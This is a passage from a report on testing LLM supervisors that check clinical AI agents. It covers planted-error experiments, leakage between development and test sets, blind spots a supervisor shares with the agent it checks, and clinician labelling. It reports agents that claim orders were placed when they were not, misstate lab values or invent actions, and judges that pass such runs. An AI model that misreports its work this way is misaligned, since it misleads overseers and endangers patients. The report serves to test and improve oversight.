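|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong patient | A lookup or order uses another patient's number | 60 | 98% |
| Dose size | A potassium or magnesium dose is ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% |
| Wrong unit | The number stays the same but its unit changes | 60 | 99% |
| Ignored result | The agent orders treatment that the lab result doesn't call for, or omits treatment that it does | 60 | 78% |
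| Skipped check | The lab lookup that should precede the order is missing | 38 | 95% |
| Misreported value | The reasoning or answer gives a value that contradicts the record | 60 | 49% |
| False completion | The order is missing, but the answer usually still reports it as done | 60 | 80% |
| Wrong code | The order uses a valid code for a different test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |

Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal. These edits had little effect on the judges' verdicts, which suggests that the judges were reacting to the clinical errors and not to signs of editing.

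All six judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were two sizes of Qwen3, two of gpt-oss, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma trained on medical data. Each judged all 669 trajectories under each of eight combinations of instructions and visible evidence, producing 32,112 verdicts in total.

### How the visible evidence changes the result

There were four levels of evidence, each adding to the one before. The table gives the results when judges were instructed to check every step.

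| What the judge sees | Δ when the final answer is unchanged | Δ when it changes | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the record returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges given only the final answer couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones, even when the error had changed the answer. When asked for an overall verdict instead of a step-by-step check, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. An evaluator who measured only the share of errors caught might have mistaken this indiscriminate flagging for moderate sensitivity.

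Giving the judge the full trajectory raised Δ to 0.75 across all the errors. Most of the gain over the final answer alone came from adding the tool calls and then the data retrieved from the record. The retrieved data alone added 0.39. A judge needs it to check whether the potassium value the agent reports matches the record.

Showing the judge the agent's reasoning gave no overall benefit and lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. The reasoning may repeat the wrong value in a confident explanation, which a judge may accept. With the full trajectory, Δ for misreported values was 0.45, the lowest of the eight types. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had noticed that the value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. A hospital could test its supervisor with and without the agent's reasoning before deciding whether to supply it.

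The results for skipped checks show why the original runs matter. Judges flagged 95% of the copies with a skipped check, but Δ for errors involving missing steps was at most 0.74, so they also flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs. For example, a supervisor that queries most potassium orders will catch those placed without a blood test, but it will also query many that had one.

Mohammadi's study separates the effect of evidence from that of instructions by showing one 14-billion-parameter judge every step of the support desk's runs and varying what it was told to do. On errors that left the reply unchanged, the judge's Δ was 1.00 when it was told to check each step and 0.69 when it was told to judge the reply. But when told to check each step, it usually passed correct runs that ended with an invented claim, such as having canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in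 the data. A medical supervisor could similarly approve a correct order along with a message telling the patient that a blood test has been booked when it hasn't. Its test set should therefore include errors in both orders and messages.

### Differences between judges, and the limits of the study

Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3 model had the highest Δ, at 0.81. MedGemma scored 0.73, so medical training did not help here. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none when they had the full trajectory. Nine cases are too few for a reliable miss rate, but a hospital would want to know about even one such miss.

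Δ doesn't show how a judge balances misses against false alarms. The larger gpt-oss model had a Δ of 0.77, close to MedGemma's, but it flagged 96% of faulty copies and 14% of correct runs, while MedGemma flagged 78% and 3%. At those rates, the gpt-oss model would catch 192 of the 200 unsafe actions in the invented hospital and raise 1,372 false alarms, while MedGemma would catch 156 and raise 294. Evaluators should report both flag rates beside Δ.

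Ghafouri estimates that only 25% of the strongest judge's flags would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. The benchmark's own grader missed errors instead, accepting all 38 skipped checks. Combining a majority of the judges with the rule-based checker caught 97% of all planted errors.

These results come from a preprint that used one simulator, short tasks and rule-based severity ratings that no clinician had reviewed. Of the 34 originals that contained a medication order, 32 were scripted, so the overdose results are weak evidence about the orders an agent would write by itself. The study did not test any closed model from a leading laboratory, and a supervisor built on one might do considerably better.

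### Natural errors on real hospital records

Evaluators can also collect the mistakes agents make when working with real records. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from the de-identified records of one academic medical center. Clinicians wrote 25 scenarios, and the researchers applied each to 30 patients, for 750 cases. In one scenario, the agent must determine whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, then answers yes or no, or reports that data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous.

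The benchmark tests clinical agents, not supervisors, but the agents make natural errors that a supervisor could review. The 16 systems answered between 65.3% and 76.1% of cases correctly, so each gave roughly 180 to 260 wrong answers. Some correct answers came from poor investigations. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when the researchers credited only runs that avoided shortcuts the clinicians had prohibited.

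One patient with cirrhosis arrived confused, with fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid can cause confusion, but nobody had sampled the fluid, so the correct answer was that data were missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them stated that there was no infection. A supervisor built on a similar model might well accept the same reasoning. When Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on a subset of cases, each system gave the same wrong answer all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases.

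The cases come from real records, but the researchers deliberately balanced likely yes, no and uncertain cases, and they warn that the proportions don't represent clinical prevalence. The correct answers came from a majority vote of three AI models, except in the 11 cases where all three disagreed and clinicians decided. In a sample of 75 cases, 70 had a majority answer, which matched a clinician's in 64. The clinicians worked from the models' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three models had overlooked.

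### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Planted errors are usually added to runs that had gone well. Ghafouri's agents passed the benchmark's grader in fewer than half of their runs, and the correct runs used for planting errors came from those successes or from scripts. Natural errors are likely to be concentrated in harder tasks, where the supervisor may also struggle.

Mohammadi made a small comparison between errors that arose in use and planted ones by letting a model run the support desk for 60 episodes. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty episodes, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of these 13 (46%), compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops (88%). In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a solution. None of the planted errors included such a reply. The sample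 is tiny, and the same model acted as agent and judge, but the difference is large.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a similar result in a larger experiment outside medicine, testing a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The system's rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and its LLM-based checks stopped 70% to 90% of theirs. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. It also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it may have been little better than chance at recognizing real mistakes.

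Training on planted errors can still help a model find real ones. Sun and colleagues trained a model largely on planted errors, and it scored 0.78 on a planted test set (F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity). They then screened 55,339 real X-ray reports with this model and GPT-4, and the two models agreed on an error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of those. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one confirmed it in 163. This yield is much higher than the 6% to 16% in the other radiology study, though the two studies looked for different errors and neither measured how many real errors the tool missed.

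Evaluators can check how well their planted errors cover the errors a model makes on its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a strict version of this check for multiplication problems. The researchers collected 100 runs in which a model had made a calculation error, cut each run just before the mistake, and generated 10,000 artificial errors at that point. The model's actual mistake was nearly always among them.

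Clinical errors are too varied to match planted errors to real ones exactly, but a hospital could collect 100 real errors in shadow mode and sort them by type, by where they occur in the run, and by whether they change the final answer. If 30 of the 100 have no similar planted error, the planted set is missing a large share of the errors the supervisor will face.

Test reports should give results for planted and natural errors separately. With Mohammadi's two catch rates, combined sensitivity would be about 78% if the test set had three planted errors for every natural one, and about 84% if it had nine. Adding planted errors would raise the score, but the supervisor would still miss more than half of the natural ones.

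## Keeping test cases separate from development

A supervisor can score well because it or its designers have already seen the test cases. Suppose a designer reads the spironolactone order, notices the seven-month-old potassium result, and adds "check the date of the last potassium result" to the supervisor's instructions. If the same order is in the test set, the supervisor will catch the problem, but that is no evidence that it would notice an old result for a drug the designer never thought about.

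Evaluators call this leakage. It is usually harder to spot than in this example, because test cases can overlap with development cases in at least five ways.

### Patient, site, date, agent version and type of error

Evaluators should merge duplicate patient records, then assign each patient's actions entirely to either the test set or the development set. Dividing actions at random can put the same patient in both. In the invented hospital, each of 2,000 patients has five actions. If an evaluator puts a random 20% of the actions in the test set, 99.8% of the test actions will belong to a patient who also has an action in the development set (1 − 0.2⁴). The designers will already know that patient's kidney function and drug list.

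When errors are planted in trajectories, each original and all its altered copies belong in the same set, either development or test. Ghafouri made an average of about two faulty copies per original, so many copies differ from each other by only a field or two. A team that has tuned its supervisor on an original and its wrong-unit copy learns little by testing on the tenfold-dose copy of the same run. Separating an original from its copies would also break the paired measure. Repeated runs of one task should also stay in the same set.

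Hospitals differ in their policies, their note templates and what their staff leave out of the record, so a vendor who claims that a supervisor works at other hospitals needs results from at least one that contributed nothing to development. A hospital that wants a supervisor only for itself can test it on its own patients. In ADVOCATE, according to ARPA-H, the health systems that supply records for building both agents will also run the later trials. Those trials will therefore provide little evidence of performance at other hospitals.

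Test cases should also be more recent than development cases. If the dates are mixed, designers can prepare for a problem that would have caught them unprepared in live use, such as a laboratory system renaming its potassium test. The supervisor's base model, a general-purpose LLM, may have learned the answers to a benchmark published before its training ended. A supervisor that can search the web might look them up.

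A new version of the clinical agent can make new mistakes. For example, the first version might often skip the potassium test, so the supervisor's designers write a rule for that, but the second version looks up the result and misreads its date. Testing the supervisor on the first version's errors would then overstate how well it protects patients from the second version's errors. The patients usually change when the version does, so if the supervisor's score falls, evaluators won't know which change caused it. They can find out by running both versions on the same simulated patients.

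Finally, evaluators can separate test cases by how the errors were generated. Ghafouri's software planted eight types of error, and a designer who has seen all eight can write an instruction for catching each one. Evaluators could keep two types out of development, such as misreported values and false completions. If tuning raises the catch rate from 70% to 90% on the six familiar types but leaves it at 60% on the other two, the designers have taught the supervisor to recognize particular errors rather than to check the agent's work more carefully. The comparison with the untuned supervisor matters because some types are harder to catch regardless of tuning.

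Few hospitals can collect a test set that is new in all five respects. A report can still state which of the five apply, for instance "new patients and later dates, but the same hospital and the same agent version".

### A locked final set

Many teams build a supervisor without training a model. They write instructions for a commercial LLM and choose the score above which it flags an action. Even if the model was never trained on a test case, that case becomes development material once anyone looks at it and then changes the prompt, its worked examples, a rule or the threshold.

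The threshold is the easiest of these to overlook. A team that chooses it using the test cases can always place it just below the lowest score among the severe cases and report that the supervisor missed none of them.

Splitting the patients into three sets keeps the test cases separate from development. The team reads the development set freely and uses it to write prompts and rules. It uses the tuning set to compare versions and choose the threshold. Someone outside the team holds the final set and runs one frozen version of the supervisor on it. If the invented hospital used 800 patients for development, 400 for tuning and 800 for the final test, the final set would contain 4,000 actions. Only about 20 of those would be severe unsafe actions, so the final set should also get a large share of any simulated or planted severe cases.

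The hospital's quality department or an outside laboratory could hold the test cases. The developer hands over the supervisor, and the holder runs it on the cases and returns only the totals. If the supervisor sends its input to a model on a vendor's servers, the test cases go there too, so the contract must forbid the vendor from keeping or reading them.

A locked test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if the developer never sees a case. Suppose the final set has 50 severe unsafe actions and the hospital allows a raw miss rate of 2%, or one miss. The example supervisor has a true miss rate of 10%, so it has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. Now suppose the developer submits 20 versions, none of them any better, and the holder answers only "pass" or "fail". If the versions' misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Versions of the same supervisor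 tend to miss the same cases, which lowers that chance, but the developer also learns something from each answer, which can raise it.

The plan should limit how many times the developer can test the supervisor on the held-out cases, and the published result should include the number of attempts used. When the developer needs to know which cases the supervisor missed, whoever holds the test set can release all of it for development and collect a new one.

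US regulators are still working out what they expect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use AI. Its general guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a non-binding draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

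In August 2026 FDA also issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments open until October 19. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, but parts of it concern independent testing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the agency is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain evaluation datasets. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares device submissions, reports that the paper identifies data contamination as a problem with public benchmarks. It also reports that, under the paper's approach, the experts who judge a device's answers should be independent of both its sponsor and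 the model's developer, even when the "expert" is an LLM.

### The Mayo Clinic judge study

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, kept its development and test cases apart better than most studies. It tested an LLM judge, not a supervisor. The judge graded answers from AIVA, an AI assistant that answers patients' questions before and after procedures. Between March 5 and August 6, 2026, 112 patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 interactions with AIVA. Physicians sorted each interaction into one of four classes, according to whether the question was within AIVA's scope and whether AIVA handled it properly. The judge later sorted the same interactions, without affecting anyone's care, and matched the physicians' classification in 93.1% of them.

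Two physicians asked AIVA 132 simulated questions, and the researchers revised the judge's prompt and tie-breaking rules where its verdicts differed from the physicians'. They then applied the finished prompt to the real interactions without changing it.

Some overlap remains because the simulated and real questions went to the same assistant in the same health system. Patients had also been using AIVA since March. The main text gives June 30 as the date the researchers accessed the judge's model, but it doesn't give the date they froze the prompt. The designers may therefore have known about some of the real conversations while they were still writing the prompt.

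The two-class results are easy to misread.

| | AIVA's response was incorrect | AIVA's response was correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge called it incorrect | 322 | 50 |
| Judge called it correct | 35 | 878 |
| Total | 357 | 928 |

Collaco and colleagues report a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 90.2%, counting a correct response as the positive case. Their judge accepted 94.6% of correct responses (878 of 928) and caught 90.2% of incorrect ones (322 of 357). A supervisor's job is to flag problems, so its positive case is an incorrect response. Its sensitivity would therefore be 90.2% and its specificity 94.6%, and it would miss almost one incorrect response in ten.

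"Incorrect" is also much broader than "unsafe". It includes incomplete answers, needless advice to call emergency services, and replies to questions outside AIVA's scope, so the judge's miss rate for dangerous answers could be higher or lower than its overall miss rate.

### How much 1,285 interactions are worth

The 1,285 interactions came from only 112 patients, or about 11.5 each. One patient's interactions tend to resemble each other because they concern the same operation and often the same instructions. A patient's eleventh question about his new knee therefore adds less information than the first question from somebody else. The usual correction is

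effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

where *n* is the number of interactions and *m* is the average number per patient. The within-patient correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if the judge's successes and failures are no more alike within a patient than between patients, and 1 if they are identical within each patient. The study doesn't report it. If it were 0.1, the denominator would be about 2.05, and the 1,285 interactions would carry the information of about 630 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for agreement would widen from the published 91.7–94.5% to about 91.1–95.1%.

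That change is small, but at a correlation of 0.3 the effective number falls to about 310, and it falls further if a few patients asked most of the questions. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for clustering and that their intervals may be too narrow as a result.

The miss rate is based on the 357 incorrect responses, about three per patient. If they are spread evenly across patients and the correlation within each patient is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 290 independent responses. The same correction applies when evaluators plant several errors in copies of one trajectory, except that the copies are grouped by original trajectory instead of by patient.

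### When the supervisor shares the agent's blind spots

Even if the test cases are perfectly separated from development, the supervisor may be too similar to the clinical agent to catch its errors. AIVA and its judge both run on Google's gemini-2.5-flash. The judge had its own knowledge base, but its prompt treated the excerpts AIVA had retrieved as the main evidence. If AIVA retrieved instructions for the wrong operation and followed them faithfully, the judge might compare the answer with those instructions and find no error.

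The judge sometimes questioned whether the excerpts were relevant. For 7 of the 50 correct responses it rejected, its stated reason was that the evidence or guidance didn't fit the patient's case. Collaco and colleagues say that the shared model family may have contributed to their results and that overlapping evidence may have caused correlated errors. They didn't test a judge built on another model, so it isn't known whether one would have caught any of the 35 incorrect responses that theirs accepted.

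Shared training data can have a similar effect. If a hospital's cardiologists have often raised spironolactone doses without a blood test, two models trained on its records may both learn that this is normal. Choosing different base models helps only if those models make different mistakes. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, 13 of 16 systems gave a definite answer about an infection that nobody had tested for.

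ARPA-H requires the supervisor's developers to build and train it independently of the clinical agent, to prevent overfitting and reduce "AI sycophancy", presumably its tendency to agree with that agent. Any team that bids for both agents must keep them technically independent. But ARPA-H also tells the two teams to pool their access to data and combine their agents into one product, and both agents will learn from the same health systems' records. Neither team may develop a base model from scratch, and the independence requirement doesn't explicitly bar them from using the same one.

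Planted errors are poorly suited to finding blind spots that the supervisor shares with the agent. Software or an evaluator chose those errors, so the supervisor is not especially likely to make the same ones. Mohammadi's judge ran on the same model as the agent, which may partly explain why it caught fewer natural errors than planted ones.

When a test uses natural errors, evaluators can run the supervisor's base model on the clinical agent's task for the same cases. Suppose the base model makes the same mistake as the agent in 50 of the invented hospital's 200 unsafe actions, and the supervisor misses 25 of those 50 but only 15 of the other 150. Then 25 of the supervisor's 40 misses come from the quarter of cases where its base model made the same mistake.

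But those 50 cases might just be hard. To check, evaluators can run a second supervisor with the same instructions and data but a different base model. If it also misses about 25 of the 50, difficulty is the more likely explanation. If it misses only 8, the first supervisor probably shares a blind spot with the agent, and the hospital has a good reason to change the supervisor's base model.

Retrieved sources need a separate test. In a test copy of the system, evaluators could change the hospital policy that both agents read so that it allows potassium results up to a year old. The spironolactone order would then comply with the policy, and a supervisor that relies only on that document would pass it. Evaluators would then repeat the run with the supervisor reading a correct, separately maintained copy. If the supervisor now flags the order, the shared document caused the miss, and a more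 capable model reading the altered policy might also have passed the order.

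## Obtaining reference labels from clinicians

Once the test cases are separate from development, someone has to decide which of them are unsafe. Software can label the simplest cases, but most need a clinician. Clinicians disagree and make mistakes, and their mistakes distort the supervisor's score. If a cardiologist wrongly labels a safe order unsafe and the supervisor passes it, the test counts the supervisor's correct decision as a missed failure.

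Adjudication is the procedure clinicians use to settle the labels, including how they resolve disagreements. It belongs in the written plan with the criteria for unsafe actions, because the same verdicts can lead to different labels under different procedures.

### Choosing and training the reviewers

Reviewers should be clinicians who regularly make the kind of decision they are judging. A heart failure cardiologist or a specialist pharmacist could review the spironolactone order, but a psychiatrist should review a reply to a patient with suicidal thoughts. If a case involves two fields, as when a man with heart failure also has failing kidneys, one reviewer can come from each.

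Experts can still read the same criterion differently, so they need practice on pilot cases. Each reviewer scores about 30 cases alone, then compares the results with answers the lead clinicians agreed on beforehand. When 2% of actions are unsafe, a random sample of 30 would probably include none, so the pilot set needs extra unsafe and borderline cases.

In the pilot, half the reviewers might count a repeat potassium test as "booked" once the agent has ordered it, while the rest want to see an appointment. The team can then reword the criterion and test it again. Once the real review starts, the team no longer changes the wording, and it leaves the pilot cases out of the final test set.

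### The case file and the first verdict

Each reviewer gets the same file for a case, containing the criterion, the hospital's policy, the agent's trajectory, and the patient's record as it stood when the agent submitted the action. Reviewers need the whole record up to that moment, even if the hospital's interface gives the supervisor only part of it. Otherwise, reviewers would also miss errors that the supervisor couldn't see, and the test would never count them.

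The file leaves out the supervisor's verdict and everything that happened afterward. A reviewer who knows that the man reached the emergency department with a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L will probably judge the order more harshly than one who doesn't.

Two reviewers then read each case separately and submit their verdicts before they discuss it. A useful form asks for:

- a verdict of unsafe, safe or cannot judge
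- the part of the criterion that the action breaks
- the severity and the likelihood of the potential harm
- for an omission, what the agent should have done and by when
- one sentence of explanation

Reviewers who answer "cannot judge" should give a reason, so that the evaluators know how to respond. If a page is missing from the file, the evaluators add it and the reviewer reads the case again. If the question is outside the reviewer's field, the evaluators send it to another reviewer. If the record itself had no potassium result, the reviewer can still judge the order, because the criterion covers missing results.

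Without this option, reviewers may guess or choose a middle rating. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later Kenyan trial, reviewers rated 40 of 1,000 AI outputs "neutral". A supervisor test could not score those outputs as either safe or unsafe.

### Majority vote, discussion or a senior reader

Suppose two clinicians review the same 200 actions. Each marks 10 as unsafe, but they have only 6 in common, so they disagree about 8. There are three common ways to settle these disagreements.

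| Method | Work for 200 actions | What the final labels hide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 600 readings | The outvoted verdict, even if it came from the only specialist |
| Two readers, then discussion | 400 readings and a meeting about 8 actions | Who gave way, and whether evidence or seniority persuaded them |
| Two readers, then a senior third reader | 400 readings and 8 more by the senior reader | That one person decided every disputed case |

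Reading and labeling can take clinicians many hours. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours annotating 13,290 statements from hospital summaries, or about seven minutes per statement. At the same rate, labeling the invented hospital's 10,000 actions would take about 1,200 hours.

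A senior reader can act as the third vote by reading only the disputed cases, without seeing the earlier verdicts. This produces the same majority labels as having that person vote on all 200 actions, but takes 408 readings instead of 600. The drawback is that it gives one person a lot of influence. Of the 14 actions that at least one of the two clinicians marked as unsafe, the senior reader decides 8, so the test set could end up with anywhere from 6 to 14 unsafe actions depending on how strict that reader is.

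Discussion is most useful when one reviewer has overlooked something, such as a potassium supplement on the third page of the drug list. It works badly when a junior doctor defers to a professor. Evaluators can limit such deference by requiring a written reason for every changed verdict and keeping both original verdicts.

A study can also combine these methods. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compared seven LLMs on medical records. Two physicians from each record's specialty rated the models' output without seeing each other's ratings or the models' names. They settled disagreements by searching the medical literature and reaching a consensus with a third, senior physician from the same specialty.

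All of these methods can leave a mistake uncorrected if both first readers make it. A third vote can't overturn two matching ones, and in the cheaper methods nobody looks again at cases where the first two readers agree. The senior reader should therefore also get some of these cases, mixed with the disputed ones so that they look alike. If the senior reader disagrees with the pair on several of them, the criterion or the training needs work.

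Some cases will remain unresolved, and dropping them makes the test easier because they are probably among the hardest. Suppose the clinicians can't settle 30 actions beyond the hospital's original 10,000, and the supervisor flagged 12 of them. Its sensitivity on the settled cases is 80% (160 of 200 unsafe actions). If the 18 unresolved actions it passed were unsafe and the 12 it flagged were safe, its sensitivity would be 73% (160 of 218). If the 12 were unsafe and the 18 were safe, it would be 81% (172 of 212). The report can give that range beside the main result.

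### Measuring agreement between clinicians

The verdicts on the 200 actions look like this:

| | Second clinician: unsafe | Second clinician: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First clinician: unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First clinician: safe | 4 | 186 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Raw agreement, the share of actions on which the two clinicians gave the same verdict, is (6 + 186) / 200, or 96%. Most of it comes from obviously safe actions. Two clinicians who each marked 10 of the 200 actions at random would still agree on about 90% of all the actions.

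Cohen's kappa, written *κ*, corrects for chance agreement:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each clinician marks 5% of actions unsafe and 95% safe, so chance agreement is (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.905. With observed agreement of 0.96, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. Kappa would be 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agreed.

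A third measure looks only at the unsafe verdicts:

agreement on unsafe cases = (2 × cases both mark unsafe) / (unsafe verdicts by the first + unsafe verdicts by the second)

Here it is 12 / 20, or 60%. If one clinician has marked an action unsafe, there is a 60% chance that the other has too. This is the most informative of the three for a supervisor test, since sensitivity is calculated from the unsafe actions.

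Kappa is hard to compare between test sets because it depends on how common unsafe actions are. If the two clinicians had each marked 100 of the 200 actions unsafe and disagreed about 8, raw agreement would again be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92. Kappa is also imprecise when unsafe actions are rare. In the original example, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.84.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1 instead. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, chose Gwet's coefficients because they are more robust than kappa when one label is rare. With two labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the clinicians marked unsafe. In the example, chance agreement is 0.095, so AC1 is about 0.96. On the scale that Pakull and colleagues use, this is "almost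 perfect agreement", although the clinicians agreed on only 60% of unsafe cases.

Every agreement coefficient becomes unstable when there are very few positive cases. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators rated 120 chatbot responses about complications of wisdom tooth surgery. On diagnosis, they put every response in the same category, so raw agreement was 100% and kappa could not be calculated. They also agreed on which responses contained a potentially harmful recommendation, but only one did. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers see how few cases a coefficient is based on.

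### What wrong labels do to the supervisor's score

The supervisor in the invented hospital has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 97%. Suppose the hospital tests it against clinicians' labels that have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

The clinicians would correctly label 180 of the 200 unsafe actions, but they would also label 98 of the 9,800 safe actions as unsafe. More than a third of their 278 "unsafe" labels would therefore be wrong.

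If the supervisor's errors are independent of the clinicians' errors, it flags 144 of the 180 and about 3 of the 98. Its apparent sensitivity is then 147 / 278, or about 53%. The test reports 131 missed failures, but 95 of those are safe actions that the supervisor was right to pass. Even a perfect supervisor would score only 65%. In general:

apparent sensitivity = [*S* × *s* × *p* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)] / [*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)]

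*S* and *C* are the supervisor's true sensitivity and specificity, *s* and *c* are those of the labels, and *p* is the prevalence. The error in apparent sensitivity arises mainly because prevalence is low and the clinicians mislabel 1% of safe actions. If half the actions in the test set were unsafe, the same labels would give an apparent sensitivity of 79%. In the hospital example, apparent specificity falls only from 97% to 96.8%.

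Errors that the supervisor and the clinicians share have the opposite effect. Both might rely on a discharge summary that wrongly says the man's potassium was checked last week, or object to any dose increase in a patient over 70. At the extreme, the supervisor passes all 20 unsafe actions that the clinicians overlooked and flags all 98 safe actions that they mislabeled, so it appears to catch 258 of 278, or 93%. The same supervisor could score 53% or 93% against labels of the same accuracy, and the score alone wouldn't show whether it was too low or too high.

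The rule for combining verdicts also changes the result. The table assumes that each clinician has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and that the clinicians' errors are independent.

| Rule for the final label | Unsafe actions labeled safe | Safe actions labeled unsafe | Supervisor's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One clinician decides | 20 | 98 | 53% |
| Unsafe if either of two says so | 2 | 195 | 42% |
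| Unsafe only if both say so | 38 | 1 | 80% |
| Majority of three | 6 | 3 | 79% |

Labeling an action unsafe when either clinician objects makes the score less accurate here than using one clinician, even though it seems cautious. Requiring both to object appears to work well unless the clinicians and the supervisor miss the same unsafe actions. If the 38 unsafe actions that this rule leaves out are subtle ones that the supervisor also passed, the supervisor's apparent sensitivity rises to about 98%.

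The majority label of three clinicians does best, and having a third clinician read only the cases where the first two disagree gives the same labels with far less reading. Real clinicians won't do quite as well as the table implies, because a case that confuses one is likely to confuse the others. Evaluators shouldn't try to correct the labels by re-reading only the cases where the supervisor disagrees with them, because this biases the result in the supervisor's favor.

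### The Kenyan primary care study

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, describe in unusual detail how they recruited and trained their reviewers. The researchers came from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust Research Programme, the health organization PATH, and Penda Health, which runs the 16 clinics in the study. They evaluated a GPT-4o tool that comments on a clinician's notes during a consultation. The tool advises human clinicians, so the study does not test a supervisor of medical AI.

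Penda advertised for reviewers on social media and received 162 applications. It offered places to 30 doctors registered and practicing in Kenya. After a half-day workshop, the doctors scored 30 calibration records that four of the study's authors had already scored and discussed. These records did not count toward the results.

To pass, a reviewer could differ from the authors by one step on at most half the answers, and never by two steps. On questions about harm, even a one-step difference was not allowed if it crossed the line between low and severe risk. Every reviewer passed, but the exercise may still have brought their answers closer together.

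The panel then reviewed 1,469 encounters. At least one doctor read each, and a second doctor read a random 10% without seeing the first doctor's scores. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), of which 37 (2.5% of the total) raised major safety concerns.

One reviewer accounted for 10 of those 37 major concerns, although 120 records, the most any reviewer read, would yield only about 3 at the average rate. That reviewer may have been stricter than the others or may have received worse cases. If all 10 were mistaken, the rate of major concerns would fall from 2.5% to 1.8%. The researchers later audited the major concerns and found that many were judgment calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable treatment that the clinician had already written down.

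The double reading covered ten percent of the sample, or about 147 encounters. These would contain about four major concerns, too few to estimate agreement on major harm. A single reading may be good enough for common findings, such as whether the tool followed local guidelines. For severe harm, the doctors' time would have been better spent on second readings of every encounter with a suspected major concern and a random sample of the rest.

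### Hippocratic AI's tiered review

Hippocratic AI took a different approach, with far more cases, to test Polaris, its telephone agent for patients. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports 306,965 test interactions with 6,527 US clinicians (6,294 nurses and 233 physicians). The company ran this review itself. Polaris contains more than thirty internal "supervisor models", but the review scored the advice of the whole system, so it doesn't show how many errors those models caught. In a separate audit of live calls, the company reports an error rate on medications of 3.1% for the main model alone and 0.01% for the full system.

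In a three-tier review, clinicians first talked to the agent and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's trained nurses then decided whether each concern was valid and how severe it was. Physicians in emergency medicine and primary care made the final decision on complex cases.

Tiering saves physicians' time for the cases that need it most. The clinician who held the conversation also knows exactly what input the agent received, while a later reader has to rely on the record.

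The later tiers could remove false concerns but couldn't recover an error that the first clinician overlooked, because the nurses in the second tier reviewed only the flagged concerns. Such an error could be counted as correct advice. The final version gave correct advice in 99.58% of interactions, an error rate of 0.42%. If the first clinicians had noticed only three errors in four, the true rate would have been 0.56%. Sending the nurses a random 1% of the unflagged interactions, about 3,000, would have given an estimate of how many errors the first tier missed.

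The comparison between versions is more convincing than the final percentage. Correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58% over four versions, and advice with a risk of severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%. Missed errors are unlikely to explain a change that large, unless the later versions' mistakes were much harder to notice.

### Can LLM juries supply the labels?

An LLM jury is a group of language models that vote on each case. If its labels were as good as a clinician's, a hospital could label all 10,000 actions cheaply. The evidence that they are as good is stronger for some questions than for others.

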